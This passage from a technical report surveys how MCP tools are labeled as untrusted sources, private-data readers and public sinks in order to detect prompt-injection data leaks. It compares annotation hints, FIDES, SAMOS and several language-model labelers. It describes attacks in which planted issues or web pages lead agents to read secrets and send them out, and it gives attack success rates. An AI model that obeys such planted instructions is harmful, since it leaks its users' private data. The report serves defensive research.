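| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and not only additions | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of outside entities | true |

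`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false. In the schema's examples for `openWorldHint`, a web search tool is open and a memory tool is closed.

The defaults are pessimistic, so an application that follows them must assume that `calculator` can destroy data and reach outsiders if its developer sets no annotations.

The schema calls all these fields hints, which may not describe the tool faithfully, and repeats the warning not to rely on them when the server is untrusted. According to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers kept the fields, called them hints, and let each application decide how much weight to give them. Most applications, according to the post, treat a server as trusted once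 the user has installed it.

### From hints to roles

The hints predate toxic flow analysis by a few months, and they fit the roles poorly:

| Role | Nearest hint | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `openWorldHint: true` | It also fits a tool that only sends data out |
| Private data | none | `readOnlyHint: true` covers reading of any kind, secret or not |
| Public sink | `openWorldHint: true` | It also fits a tool that only brings data in |

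The destructive role has a closer match in `destructiveHint`.

If the developers of the five example tools annotated them honestly, `fetch_url` would be marked read-only and open-world. `send_email` and `create_issue` would be marked open-world, not read-only and not destructive. `read_file`, which can open the programmer's passwords, would have the same hints as `calculator`, read-only and closed-world. A scanner that relied on the hints alone would have no reason to label either as a private-data tool, so it would report no data leak. If it labeled every read-only tool as a private-data tool and every open-world tool as both an untrusted source and a public sink, it would report 27 flows, 24 of them false.

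Combining the read-only and open-world hints doesn't solve the problem. A scanner might assume that a tool with both hints only brings data in, and so label `fetch_url` a source but not a sink. This mistake could happen even though the read-only hint is truthful, since requesting a page changes nothing.

The meaning of "open world" also depends on where the server runs. Model Context Protocol notes that "external" could mean outside a company's network or outside the user's machine, so two developers could annotate the same wiki search differently. It advises treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

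Several people have proposed fields that match the roles more closely. In March the open proposals included `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and a set of trust and sensitivity annotations that GitHub and OpenAI staff drafted after running into the gaps in production. The blog post also quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested a separate marker for each of the three roles. The July schema includes none of these fields. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering the future of annotations, including whether a tool's responses should carry them too.

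### FIDES

Two other schemes do separate reading from sending. Microsoft offers FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES attaches two labels to the content a tool returns. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label marks it as public, private or "user identity", the highest level, for things like credentials. A tool that sends data out can also have a cap on how confidential the agent's context may be when the agent calls it. Together, the labels and the cap can express all three roles. Untrusted output indicates an untrusted source, private output indicates a private-data tool, and a cap of "public" indicates a public sink.

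The developer who builds the agent writes the labels in the code of its tools. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues. Its issue reader marks every issue as untrusted, and marks it public or private after checking whether the project is public. Because the tool computes this label at each call, the label can reflect the project's visibility, which a fixed tool definition leaves out. The tool that posts comments, however, has a fixed cap on how private the data the agent has read can be. With a cap of "public", the tool would refuse to comment on a private project once the agent had read one of the project's issues, even though no outsider could see the comment.

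A wrong label in a scanner produces a wrong report, but in FIDES it can let an attack through or block legitimate work. In Microsoft's walkthrough, a planted issue contains instructions for the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. FIDES blocks the comment because the file reader labels its output private and the comment tool accepts only public data. If the developer had forgotten to label the file reader's output, FIDES would have treated the secrets as public, and the comment tool's limit would not have stopped them.

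Microsoft treats unlabeled output as untrusted and public by default, and calls this secure because a forgotten label "fails closed". This is true for integrity, but "public" is the most permissive value for confidentiality. FIDES has another defense that might stop the attack earlier. It hides untrusted text from the main model unless the developer turns this off.

Overly strict labels also cause problems. FIDES combines labels by keeping the most restrictive one, so a single untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted. Tools that don't accept untrusted contexts then stop working or need the user's approval. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be too conservative. Developers can run FIDES without blocking anything and check the log for calls it would have blocked, which also helps them find bad labels.

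### SAMOS

Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway between agent applications and MCP servers. It labels each tool as a whole, with a read confidentiality for the data the tool reads and a write confidentiality for the places it writes to. Each is either high or low. For example, `read_file` would have a high read label and `send_email` a low write label. Five optional annotations list the network addresses, folders, environment variables, programs and software libraries a tool needs.

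SAMOS has no label for text that an attacker could have written. In the thesis's version of the GitHub attack, it uses low confidentiality as a stand-in, so once the agent has read issues from a public project, the gateway blocks access to private ones. This works for public issues but would work less well for an inbox, which is an untrusted source but is also private, and so would get a high read label.

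Ntousakis considers the developer best placed to write the labels, but the administrator who deploys the tool can add or change them. SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly. If somebody labels `read_file` low by mistake, reading a password file won't raise the session's confidentiality, so that read won't cause SAMOS to block a later email. SAMOS will also block a tool that reads public manuals if it is labeled high and the agent has already read a public issue.

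Labeling whole tools is awkward when one tool handles both public and private data, as GitHub's file reader does. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool so that it reports the confidentiality of each result, or splitting it into a public and a private version. He names manual annotation as the main limitation, because it may not scale and different deployments may label the same tool differently. The thesis tests SAMOS only on the GitHub attack and doesn't measure how accurately people assign the labels.

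### How many tools have annotations

MCP's hints are the only scheme here with data on how developers use them. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested the tool list from every remote server in the official MCP registry in July 2026. Of the 98,291 tools they received from 4,838 servers, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints.

That figure is misleading because one publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and set all four hints on all of them. Without that publisher, 52.8% of tools had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four. The publisher's usual combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% once Trofimov and Novikov removed its servers. The hints could still be right if the publisher's tools are alike, but a scanner learns little about any one tool from hints set by template.

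Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly selected 400 servers that users install on their own machines and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In his hand-picked sample of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common annotations are.

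Of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none. A scanner that uses hints will therefore often have them for all of a server's tools or for none.

### How often the annotations are right

Neither census checked the hints against what the tools do. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing so in *When Neither Side Confirms*, because they read source code. They used a rule-based program to pick out tools that might be destructive from 1,000 code repositories in the official registry. Two language models then judged a sample of 366 of these tools, with a third settling disagreements, and classed 269 as destructive.

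Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools (95% interval 43% to 88%) had neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own. Under MCP's defaults, an application should treat a tool with no annotations as destructive, so a false "read-only" or "non-destructive" annotation matters more than a missing one. About 5.4% of the destructive tools that the program picked out had such a false annotation and no confirmation step. Including destructive tools that the program missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

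These error rates may include labels that aren't wrong. Yao and colleagues counted sending a message as destructive, whereas MCP contrasts destructive changes with additions, so the developer of `send_email` could set `destructiveHint` to false in good faith and be counted as wrong. The language models also leaned toward "destructive". Two people checked 60 of the tools and were sure about 56. They disagreed with the models on five of those, each time judging the action reversible or harmless.

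None of the three studies measured how often `openWorldHint`, the hint that matters most for sources and sinks, is correct. Developers also have little practical reason to set the hints carefully. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source agent applications and toolkits, and in 39 of them a destructive hint did not change whether the user had to approve a call.

### Review before publication

Before listing a server, a directory could check its annotations by comparing them with the source code or calling the tools in a sandbox. None of the three studies compares servers that passed such a review with servers that didn't, so they don't show how much review would improve accuracy. The official registry apparently doesn't test servers thoroughly, since 150 of Afsar's 400 servers failed to start for reasons other than missing credentials or packages.

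Some curated registries verify who made a server and that nobody has swapped the program. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* describes the company's own registry, which verifies a server's signatures and confirms that the program was built from the expected source code. These checks give users more reason to trust the developer's annotations, but an honest developer can still set `openWorldHint` wrongly, and the build check would not catch the mistake.

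### The developer's word against the scanner's

The developer knows the code, including who can receive a message from `send_email` when the description doesn't make that clear. But the developer knows no more than the scanner about how each user will set the tool up. Whoever installs the tool may be the best person to supply the labels that depend on the setup, and SAMOS allows them to do so.

Developers may want their servers to look safe, whereas a scanner can apply one standard to every tool, including the many without annotations. But the rule-based program in Yao and colleagues' study missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, partly because it failed to find some tools at all. A scanner is also not fully independent of the developer, who writes the descriptions as well as the hints and, if hostile, can falsify both.

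A hostile developer has more reason to hide a tool's role than to invent one. So a scanner can reasonably add a label when the developer has set `openWorldHint` to true, but should require other evidence before removing one when the developer has set it to false. A missing hint is harder to use, because applying the default of true would make every unannotated tool a possible source and sink. By these counts, around half of all tools are unannotated, and most of the resulting flows would probably be false.

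Comparing the results of the two methods can also reveal mistakes. If a developer marks a tool called `delete_records` as read-only, the name and the hint conflict, and somebody should look at the code. Similarly, according to Model Context Protocol, software that enforces security policies can use imperfect hints as long as it compares them with other signals.

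## Labels inferred by a language model

A language model can recognize that `browse_web` fetches pages even if "browse" isn't on a keyword list. It can also use general knowledge about software to fill gaps in a tool's description. For example, the description of a tool that reads GitHub issues may not mention that strangers write them. Unlike a keyword rule, though, a model may label the same tool differently from one run to the next, and it can give a plausible reason for a wrong label.

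### The Shanghai census

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, set out to count the published MCP tools that an attacker could use in a data leak. They collected servers from two directories and a public list on GitHub, and kept those that a single command can install and start, which left 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. Their system, MCP-SEC, started each server, requested its tool list, and stored the tool definitions.

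The labeler assigns three labels, one for each step of a leak:

- An **external ingestion tool** can fetch text from outside sources that an attacker may control. Examples are web fetchers, search tools and social media connectors. This is the source role.
- A **privacy access tool** can read sensitive local data or data about the user, such as files, contacts or search history. This is the private-data role.
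- A **network access tool** can send or publish arbitrary text to outside endpoints, for example by email. This is close to the public sink role, but not the same.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, assigns the labels. Zhao and colleagues chose it as a compromise between reasoning ability and price. They say that rules couldn't reliably interpret such varied descriptions and that smaller models were too unreliable in early trials, but they give no figures for either claim.

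The prompt lists all of a server's tools together, so the model can judge each one alongside the others, as an agent would see them. This should help with terse descriptions. A tool called `get_item` could return almost anything, but next to `list_inbox` and `send_reply` it probably returns an email. This design also takes far fewer model calls than one prompt per tool. However, a server with a hundred tools needs a long prompt with many labels to keep apart, and the wording of one tool can influence the label of another. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare this design with labeling tools one at a time, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

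The prompt tells the model to read each tool's description and schema, work out what the tool does, and assign any labels that fit. It suggests considering the ingestion label for a tool that takes a web address and returns arbitrary text, and both the privacy and network labels for a tool that reads a file and can upload its contents.

### Two tools on the reviewers' form

For each tool, the model returns four things, and a reviewer then marks the label as correct or incorrect. Zhao and colleagues print the form for `read_file`, from a server called Filesystem:

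1. **Original description:** "Reads the entire content of a specified file as UTF-8 text."
2. **Summary:** "Reads local file contents."
3. **Reasoning:** the tool reads a file at a given path, which indicates access to private data.
4. **Label:** privacy access tool.

GPT-4o's summary describes the file as local, a detail missing from the description that GPT-4o presumably inferred from the server's name or its other tools. The label is right for the programmer in the worked example but would be wrong for a `read_file` limited to published manuals. All four outputs would be the same in that case, and a reviewer would have no reason to reject the label.

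The second printed form is for `unified_search`, which searches online sources such as Google Scholar and YouTube. GPT-4o correctly labels it an external ingestion tool, but its summary calls these sources "multiple connected data sources", which could also describe a company's own records. The label is correct because the sources are online, and the summary leaves that out. GPT-4o's stated reason, that the tool can retrieve a broad range of information, would be just as true of a search through private files.

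### How reliable the census labels are

Three people reviewed the labels independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. Zhao and colleagues took the outcome as the ground truth and scored GPT-4o against it:

| Census label | Role | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Source | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Privacy access | Private data | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Network access | Public sink | 81.1% | 99.6% |
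| Overall | | 85.5% | 98.0% |

About one in seven of the labels GPT-4o assigned was wrong, and it missed about one in fifty of the labels the reviewers thought it should have assigned. A scanner that used these labels would tend to report false flows more often than it missed real ones.

These figures probably overstate the model's performance, because the reviewers saw its summary, reasoning and proposed label while judging it, with the original description for reference. People checking a suggested answer tend to accept it, especially one with a sensible explanation. Recall is likely to be the most overstated, since a reviewer can only find a missing label by thinking of a role that the model's account of the tool doesn't mention.

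The reviewers also worked quickly, taking about ten seconds for a simple tool and 50 to 60 seconds for a complex one like `unified_search`. The whole review took 71 hours, or 21 seconds per tool. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether this is one reviewer's time or the total for all three, in which case each reviewer averaged about seven seconds per tool.

The reported Fleiss' kappa for agreement between the reviewers is 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. It doesn't show that the reviewers judged independently of the model, since all three read the same suggestions, which may have led them to agree. They still disagreed on some labels despite seeing the same suggestions.

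### From 5,666 tools to 1,062

The analysis of descriptions flagged 5,666 tools, 46% of the total, as having at least one of the three roles. Zhao and colleagues then tested the flagged tools in Cursor. For each label, their system wrote a request that named the tool, entered it with a simulated keyboard and mouse, and saved the chat log. Where they could, they planted markers, such as fake secrets for a private-data tool to read. GPT-4o judged from the log whether the tool had behaved as labeled, and three reviewers checked the verdicts. GPT-4o's precision at this stage was 95.1% and its recall 98.8%, but those figures measure how well it judged chat logs, which is much easier than predicting behavior from a description.

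The test confirmed 1,062 tools, which is 8.7% of all the tools and 19% of the flagged ones. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of the other 4,604 flagged tools had wrong labels and how many they couldn't test, but their other figures put limits on both counts.

If 5,666 is the number of tools before the reviewers corrected the labels, a precision of 85.5% means that roughly 820 had wrong labels, which would account for 18% of the drop. If it is the number after corrections, none of the drop came from errors the reviewers had caught. Either way, more than four-fifths of the tools that dropped out had labels that people had accepted based on the text.

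Many of those tools probably never ran properly. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers couldn't easily get, for example because the service required a credit card check or a company login. Others depended on databases, desktop programs or other software that would have taken a lot of work to set up at this scale, and several failed even when set up correctly. If the flagged tools were spread evenly over the servers, missing tokens would account for about 1,700 of them. Together with the 820 possible errors, that would make about 2,500, leaving about 2,100 tools with no stated cause. Some of those may have run properly and turned out to be mislabeled.

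So 19% is a lower bound on the labeler's precision. Zhao and colleagues present 8.7% as the share of MCP tools that attackers can realistically use, but it doesn't measure how many tools have a role. For example, a Slack tool that failed for lack of a token works for anyone who has one, and a scanner should label it for that person. If 5,666 is the uncorrected count and the reviewers were right, about 40% of all the tools have at least one role.

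### What the network label misses

Of the 487 tools that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as sources, only six also had the network label. This looks too low, because any tool like `fetch_url` has both roles. For example, Bright Data, a web-scraping server, has 18 confirmed sources in the census but no tools with the network label.

The prompt may be partly responsible, since it tells the model to consider the ingestion label for a tool that takes an address but doesn't mention that the same address can carry data out. The reviewers evidently accepted most such labels as complete. The test in Cursor couldn't have found the omission either, because it tried each tool only in the roles it had already been given. The 99.6% recall for network tools therefore applies only to tools that plainly send something.

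In another respect the label is too broad, because it covers sending text to any outside service, whoever can read it there. In their attack tests, Zhao and colleagues used tools that create an issue in Linear, a project tracker, or post a message in Slack. In most companies only colleagues would see the issue or message, so these tools wouldn't be public sinks.

At least one entry also looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues list a server for Hacker News, a public discussion site, among the ten with the most risky tools, and they count nine network tools and no sources on it. But they write in the text that such servers have many ingestion tools. The list contains other errors, so the mistake may be in the table rather than in the labels.

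### Whether the labeled tools worked in attacks

Zhao and colleagues also combined labeled tools into ten chains, each with a source, a private-data tool and a network tool. They attacked each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval turned on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain closest to the worked example, `fetch` followed by `read_file` and `send_mail`, leaked data in eight of its ten attempts.

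The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool for creating folders in an online music collection. A folder name can hold stolen text, so the last tool meets the definition of a network tool. But the three tools were so unrelated that the planted instructions never got the agent to use them in sequence. A yes/no label doesn't distinguish a sink like this from an email tool.

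Whether an attack succeeded also depended on the model running the agent. With the `fetch` chain, every attack failed against GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in all the applications where the researchers tested them, while most succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tools had the same roles in each case, so a role label alone doesn't show that an attack will succeed.

### The Arizona study

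In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues at Arizona State University (2026) looked only for tools that could carry an indirect prompt injection, which are sources in the terms used above. Their system, MCPSEC (not the Shanghai group's MCP-SEC), reads only the tool definitions, which they point out are sometimes all an outsider can get. Of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, 3,007 (16%) gave a remote address but neither a package to install nor a link to source code.

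Many different programs could fit the same tool definition. They must all share some behavior. For example, any program that returns the comments on an issue has to get them from somewhere and put them in its output. Other behavior may vary, such as whether the program shortens the comments or filters out suspicious text. MCPSEC therefore uses the model to consider plausible versions of the program, and it keeps a possible path for an attacker's text if at least one version would contain that path.

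The analysis has two stages. In the first, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, works out where data could travel:

1. One call reads the definitions of all the server's tools and lists the outside services and data stores they involve. This gives every later call the same picture of the server.
2. A call for each tool adds components that the definitions don't mention but a working program might have, such as a cache. The prompt asks the model to include these even on weak evidence.
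3. Another call for each tool records which way data flows, whether it may contain an attacker's text, and how much the tool changes it.
4. Ordinary code joins the answers into paths from an outside source to the tool's output, and checks that each path is complete.

In the second stage, the model rates every path on four conditions: whether the text arrives intact, who could write it, whether the output can express an instruction, and whether anything filters the text on the way. `fetch_url` would do badly on all four because it returns the full text of pages that anyone can write, apparently unfiltered. A tool that returns only a number would be much safer on the third condition. For each path that it classifies as vulnerable, the model also writes a short attack scenario. MCPSEC flags any tool with at least one such path.

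The scenarios can point to sources that are easy to overlook. In one scenario MCPSEC generated, an attacker puts instructions in the description of a Slack user group. Somebody else later changes the group's name using a tool that appears only to write, and the tool returns the old description along with the new details. Zhang and colleagues found support for this in the source code, but couldn't test it without a paid Slack workspace and the right permissions.

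### How Zhang and colleagues tested MCPSEC

The researchers drew 20 servers at random from a list of 86 popular ones and took up to ten tools from each, for a total of 177. The servers all had public source code, which the researchers withheld from MCPSEC and used only for checking.

The researchers established the ground truth by attacking the tools. Where they controlled the outside source, such as an issue or a message, they planted a harmless code word in it, called the tool, and looked for the code word in the output. They then replaced it with real injection text, but only inside their own running copy of the server, so that no attack text appeared on a public service. A tool counted as vulnerable if the text reached the output in a form that could still work as an instruction, whether or not a model would obey it. A source label should likewise not depend on whether a model would obey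 the text.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed 95 vulnerable tools. This is a firmer ground truth than the Shanghai census has, because it rests on what the tools did and not on people's opinion of a description. However, the researchers couldn't test some of the other 82 tools, because the service required a paid plan, because a test would have deleted something or been visible to others, or for similar reasons. They therefore have no list of tools known to be safe, and report recall but not precision.

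Counting every unconfirmed tool as a false alarm still gives the lowest possible precision. The last row of this table is added for comparison.

| Labeler | Tools flagged (of 177) | Confirmed tools found (of 95) | Recall | Minimum precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic baseline, GPT-5.4 | 98 | 81 | 85.3% | 83% |
| MCPSEC, GPT-5.4 | 143 | 94 | 98.9% | 66% |
| MCPSEC, Qwen3.8-27B | 154 | 95 | 100% | 62% |
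| MCPSEC, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 164 | 95 | 100% | 58% |
| Flagging every tool | 177 | 95 | 100% | 54% |

The agentic baseline is GPT-5.4 working in a sandbox with the same definitions and basic instructions, and it can revise its answer. MCPSEC flagged 45 more tools than the baseline, but only 13 more were confirmed.

High recall means little on this sample, as the last row shows. Zhang and colleagues picked servers that read outside data, and more than half of the tools were confirmed as vulnerable. A labeler that always answered "source" would have perfect recall, and MCPSEC with DeepSeek came close to that by flagging 93% of the tools. On a sample with more tools like `calculator`, flagging tools this readily could produce a much larger share of false alarms.

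MCPSEC's true precision with GPT-5.4 is probably about three in four. Zhang and colleagues checked its 143 attack scenarios against the source code and judged 105 plausible and three partly plausible. Many of the false alarms came from tools that write data or click on something. `create_issue` could easily cause a false alarm, since a cautious labeler may treat the confirmation it returns as containing other people's text.

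### What made the difference in the prompts

The Arizona comparison is the better evidence on prompt design because its baselines used the same model and definitions as MCPSEC. A single prompt per tool found 80 of the 95 confirmed tools, and letting the model reconsider found one more. The agent made no revisions in 116 of the 177 cases, and revision changed the verdict or a rating for only 15 tools.

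Splitting the question into steps added 13 more. The agentic baseline judged each tool as a whole, so it tended to treat operations like merging a pull request or looking up a user's profile as trusted exchanges with GitHub. MCPSEC examined each field a tool returned. Other users write pull request titles and profile biographies, so either can contain an attacker's instructions. Twelve of the baseline's 14 misses were on collaboration and communication servers, a group that includes GitHub and Slack.

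Some of the gain came from MCPSEC's prompts telling the model to keep doubtful possibilities, which would raise recall even without better reasoning. A fairer test would give the single prompt the same instruction, or compare the methods at the same number of flags. On the 97 tools that both MCPSEC and the agentic baseline flagged, Zhang and colleagues found that MCPSEC's ratings on the four conditions agreed with human judgments 86.6% of the time, against 77.3% for the baseline. The human raters worked without seeing the system's answers, unlike the reviewers in the Shanghai census.

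MCPSEC cost $1.65 per server on average with GPT-5.4. With about nine tools from each server, that is about 19 cents per tool, so labeling all the tools in the Shanghai census would cost about $2,300. A scanner's operator could afford this if the scanner stored the labels, but might not want to pay it again for every user's scan.

The analysis depends on tool definitions being truthful, though they may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues also leave malicious servers out of scope. If a developer described a web fetcher as a calculator, MCPSEC would base its analysis on how a calculator might plausibly behave.

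### AgentArmor's labels for parameters and results

The Shanghai and Arizona systems label a tool as a whole. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed scheme from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. The AgentArmor defense runs alongside an agent and blocks suspicious tool calls. It needs labels for every tool, and Wang, Liu and colleagues consider writing them by hand too laborious and error-prone.

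AgentArmor labels each parameter and each return value with a confidentiality level and an integrity level, each high, middle or low. These levels correspond to the roles much as they do in Microsoft's FIDES. AgentArmor blocks data from flowing into a parameter with a lower confidentiality level than the data has, so a parameter with middle or low confidentiality acts as a public sink for highly confidential data.

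Before the agent runs, the automatic labeler goes through each tool's description in four steps:

1. It extracts the parameters, with their names, types and descriptions.
2. It decides whether each parameter is itself data, like the body of an email, or refers to data elsewhere, like a file path, and whether the tool reads or writes that data.
3. It works out how the return value depends on the parameters.
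4. It assesses the risk from the tool's origin and operation, and assigns levels by fixed rules.

A second labeler works while the agent runs. It uses a language model to label each tool the first time it appears, and it scans tool results for sensitive content.

Recording what a tool does to other data can reveal roles that a label on the whole tool would miss. Wang and colleagues give the example of `git_clone`, which copies a code repository from the internet to the user's machine. It may return only a harmless-looking message that the copy succeeded, but AgentArmor also records the new folder and gives it its own levels. If `read_file` later opens a file from that folder, the system can treat the text as untrusted, even though `read_file` is not an untrusted source when it opens the user's own notes.

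The fixed rules in the last step are much cruder. They depend on where the tool comes from:

| Origin of the tool | Confidentiality of parameters | Integrity of results | Confidentiality of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, public | middle | low | low |
| External, official | middle | middle | low |
| Internal, public | high | middle | high |
| Internal, trusted | high | high | high |

The rules work well on `fetch_url` and `read_file` in the worked example. `fetch_url` is an external public tool, so its results get low integrity, which makes it a source. Its address parameter gets middle confidentiality, so an agent can't send the contents of a private file through it. This covers the tool's role as a sink, which the Shanghai census seems to miss. `read_file` is an internal tool, so the rules label its output highly confidential. But they would label the output of `calculator` the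 same way if it ran on the programmer's own machine.

If GitHub's official server counts as external and official, its results get low confidentiality even when they come from a private project. In the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, the confidentiality check would then let the agent copy private details into a public pull request. AgentArmor might still stop the attack, because it also checks whether untrusted text led the agent to make a call. Scanning the results for sensitive content might also raise their confidentiality level, but Wang and colleagues don't explain which label applies when the scan disagrees with the label based on the server.

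Wang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for AgentArmor's automatic labeler. Their results are for the whole defense on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and Slack. AgentArmor cut the share of successful attacks from 41% to 3%, and the agent completed 72% of its tasks, compared with 73% without the defense. These results depend on a separate language model component that works out what prompted each tool call. The paper doesn't say whether the labels in the test came from the automatic labeler or from people, so the AgentDojo results aren't evidence that the automatic labels are right.

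### The three labelers compared

| | Zhao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Names, descriptions and schemas of all a server's tools, in one prompt | The same information for up to ten tools per server, over several prompts | Tool descriptions and the tool's origin, plus results while the agent runs |
| Output | Up to three role labels per tool, with a reason | Source or not, with four ratings and an attack scenario | Confidentiality and integrity levels for each parameter and result |
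| Measured errors | Precision 81–87%, recall 96–99.6% | Precision at least 66%, recall 98.9% | None reported |
| Likely weak points | Sink role of web fetchers | Tools that only write or click | Private data from official outside services |
| Cost | 75 seconds of computing and 21 seconds of review per tool, live tests not included in the review | $1.65 per server | 21 seconds for the whole defense, labeling not given separately |
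| Labeling model | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.4 (2026), repeated with Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Not named |

The 75 seconds in the cost row include the tests in Cursor, so labeling alone took less. Reviewing the live tests took another 143 hours.

The precision figures aren't comparable. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with people who had seen the model's answer, on a broad sample of tools. Zhang and colleagues measured working attacks on popular servers and counted untested tools as errors, so their figure probably understates precision. The studies also don't show whether GPT-5.4 labels tools more precisely than the much older GPT-4o, because no one has run both on the same tools against the same ground truth.

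The Arizona reruns suggest that changing the model can matter as much as changing the prompt. Given identical prompts, different models flagged between 143 and 164 tools, so a scanner that switched models could start reporting new sources on servers that hadn't changed. A single model's labels can also vary between runs. Zhao and colleagues cite randomness as a reason for having people check the labels, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove it. None of the three groups reports how often a tool gets the same label when the same model labels it twice.

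## How label errors become missed or false flows

The reference labels in the Shanghai census came from people reading tool descriptions, while those in the Arizona study came from attacks on the tools, so the same label can be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

### Four meanings of a correct label

A label can match a tool's description, its code, its behavior in a test, or the user's deployment. For example, the source label on `fetch_url` matches its description, which says that the tool returns the text of a web page. If the code returns only the page's length, the label doesn't match the code. A test could show that the tool fails on every page with a login, so no outside text gets through. And if the user's company blocks all sites except its own, the tool isn't a source for that user, even if the code returns the full text.

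Zhang and colleagues checked the 143 tools MCPSEC had flagged against progressively stronger evidence:

| Evidence | What the evaluators looked for | Share of the 143 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition only | A plausible attack scenario | 85% |
| Source code as well | A scenario that still holds, at least partly | 76% |
| A run with ordinary inputs | Outside content in the output, in a form that could carry instructions | 73% |
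| Planted text | A confirmed vulnerability | 66% |

The last figure is a minimum, because the researchers couldn't plant text for every tool. Of the 38 scenarios that the source code contradicted or only partly supported, 24 failed because the tools reduced outside content to things like identifiers, counts or status codes. Only six involved a working filter.

The human reviewers also changed their ratings after reading the code. Their agreement with MCPSEC about whether a tool's output could express an instruction fell from 86.7% of tools, when they had only the definitions, to 62.9%, although MCPSEC's ratings stayed the same. Reviewers who read only descriptions therefore miss some of what the labeler misses, and their agreement with it is weak evidence about what the code does.

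### When the answer depends on the user

The label that matters to a user is the one that is true in their own deployment. In the worked example, a scanner that reads only definitions would report three flows at best, and would report the same three however the programmer had set up the tools. The number of real flows varies:

| `read_file` can open | `create_issue` writes to | Real flows | False flows in the report |
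|---|---|---|---|
| The home directory | A public project | 3 | 0 |
| The home directory | A private project | 2 | 1 |
| Only published manuals | A public project | 0 | 3 |
| Only published manuals | A private project | 0 | 3 |

The project's visibility affects only one flow. The folder affects all three, because `read_file` is the only private-data tool.

People who write reference labels need a rule for such cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labeled 120 MCP tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas, choosing the strongest capability that the text indicated. Under that rule, `read_file` counts as a private-data tool unless its definition indicates otherwise. The rule is sensible for a warning, but a labeler that follows it perfectly will still produce false flows for the programmer with the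 manuals.

It can also be hard to decide which label is right for a tool in a given deployment. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, a defense that labels an agent's tools and blocks risky sequences of calls. In a test on ordinary tasks, it raised two false alarms, both because the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", before trying to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest marking the Wikipedia tool as trusted in a real deployment. That would stop the false alarms, but it would also hide a place where an attacker could plant instructions, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

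### From three labels to one flow

A scanner reports a true flow only if it finds all three labels. Suppose one tool fills each role, and the labeler's errors on the three tools are independent, meaning that a mistake on one makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. The chance of finding the flow is then the product of the three recalls. With the rates that Zhao and colleagues measured against reviewers who had seen GPT-4o's answers, that is

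0.992 × 0.958 × 0.996 ≈ 0.95.

The chance that all three labels in a reported flow are right is the product of the three precisions:

0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811 ≈ 0.60.

Both results are calculated from the published rates, and Zhao and colleagues didn't score whole flows this way. A labeler that gets one label in seven wrong would have at least one wrong label in about two out of five reported flows.

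The 60% figure is based on labels that match the tools' descriptions. If one in five of the private-data labels that match the description were wrong in the user's deployment, as with the folder of manuals, the figure would fall to about 48%. The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, since none of these studies measured it.

Label errors may not be independent. GPT-4o labeled all of a server's tools in one prompt, so one mistake about the server could affect many labels. Some tools also fill several roles, and a labeler that misinterprets such a tool may get every role wrong. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 19 of these tools, including a command runner that fills all three roles.

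Whether label errors are independent matters much more for false flows than for missed ones. The chance of finding the flow would be 94.6% if the three kinds of miss never coincided and 95.8% if they overlapped as much as possible. The chance that a reported flow is right could be anywhere from 53% to 81%, because wrong labels are common enough for their overlap to matter.

It is less certain that the rates apply to a particular agent. The census mostly missed that web fetchers can act as sinks, so the 99.6% recall for sinks doesn't reflect that role. The chance of detecting the flow that leaves through a second call to `fetch_url` could therefore be far below 95%.

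### Several tools in a role

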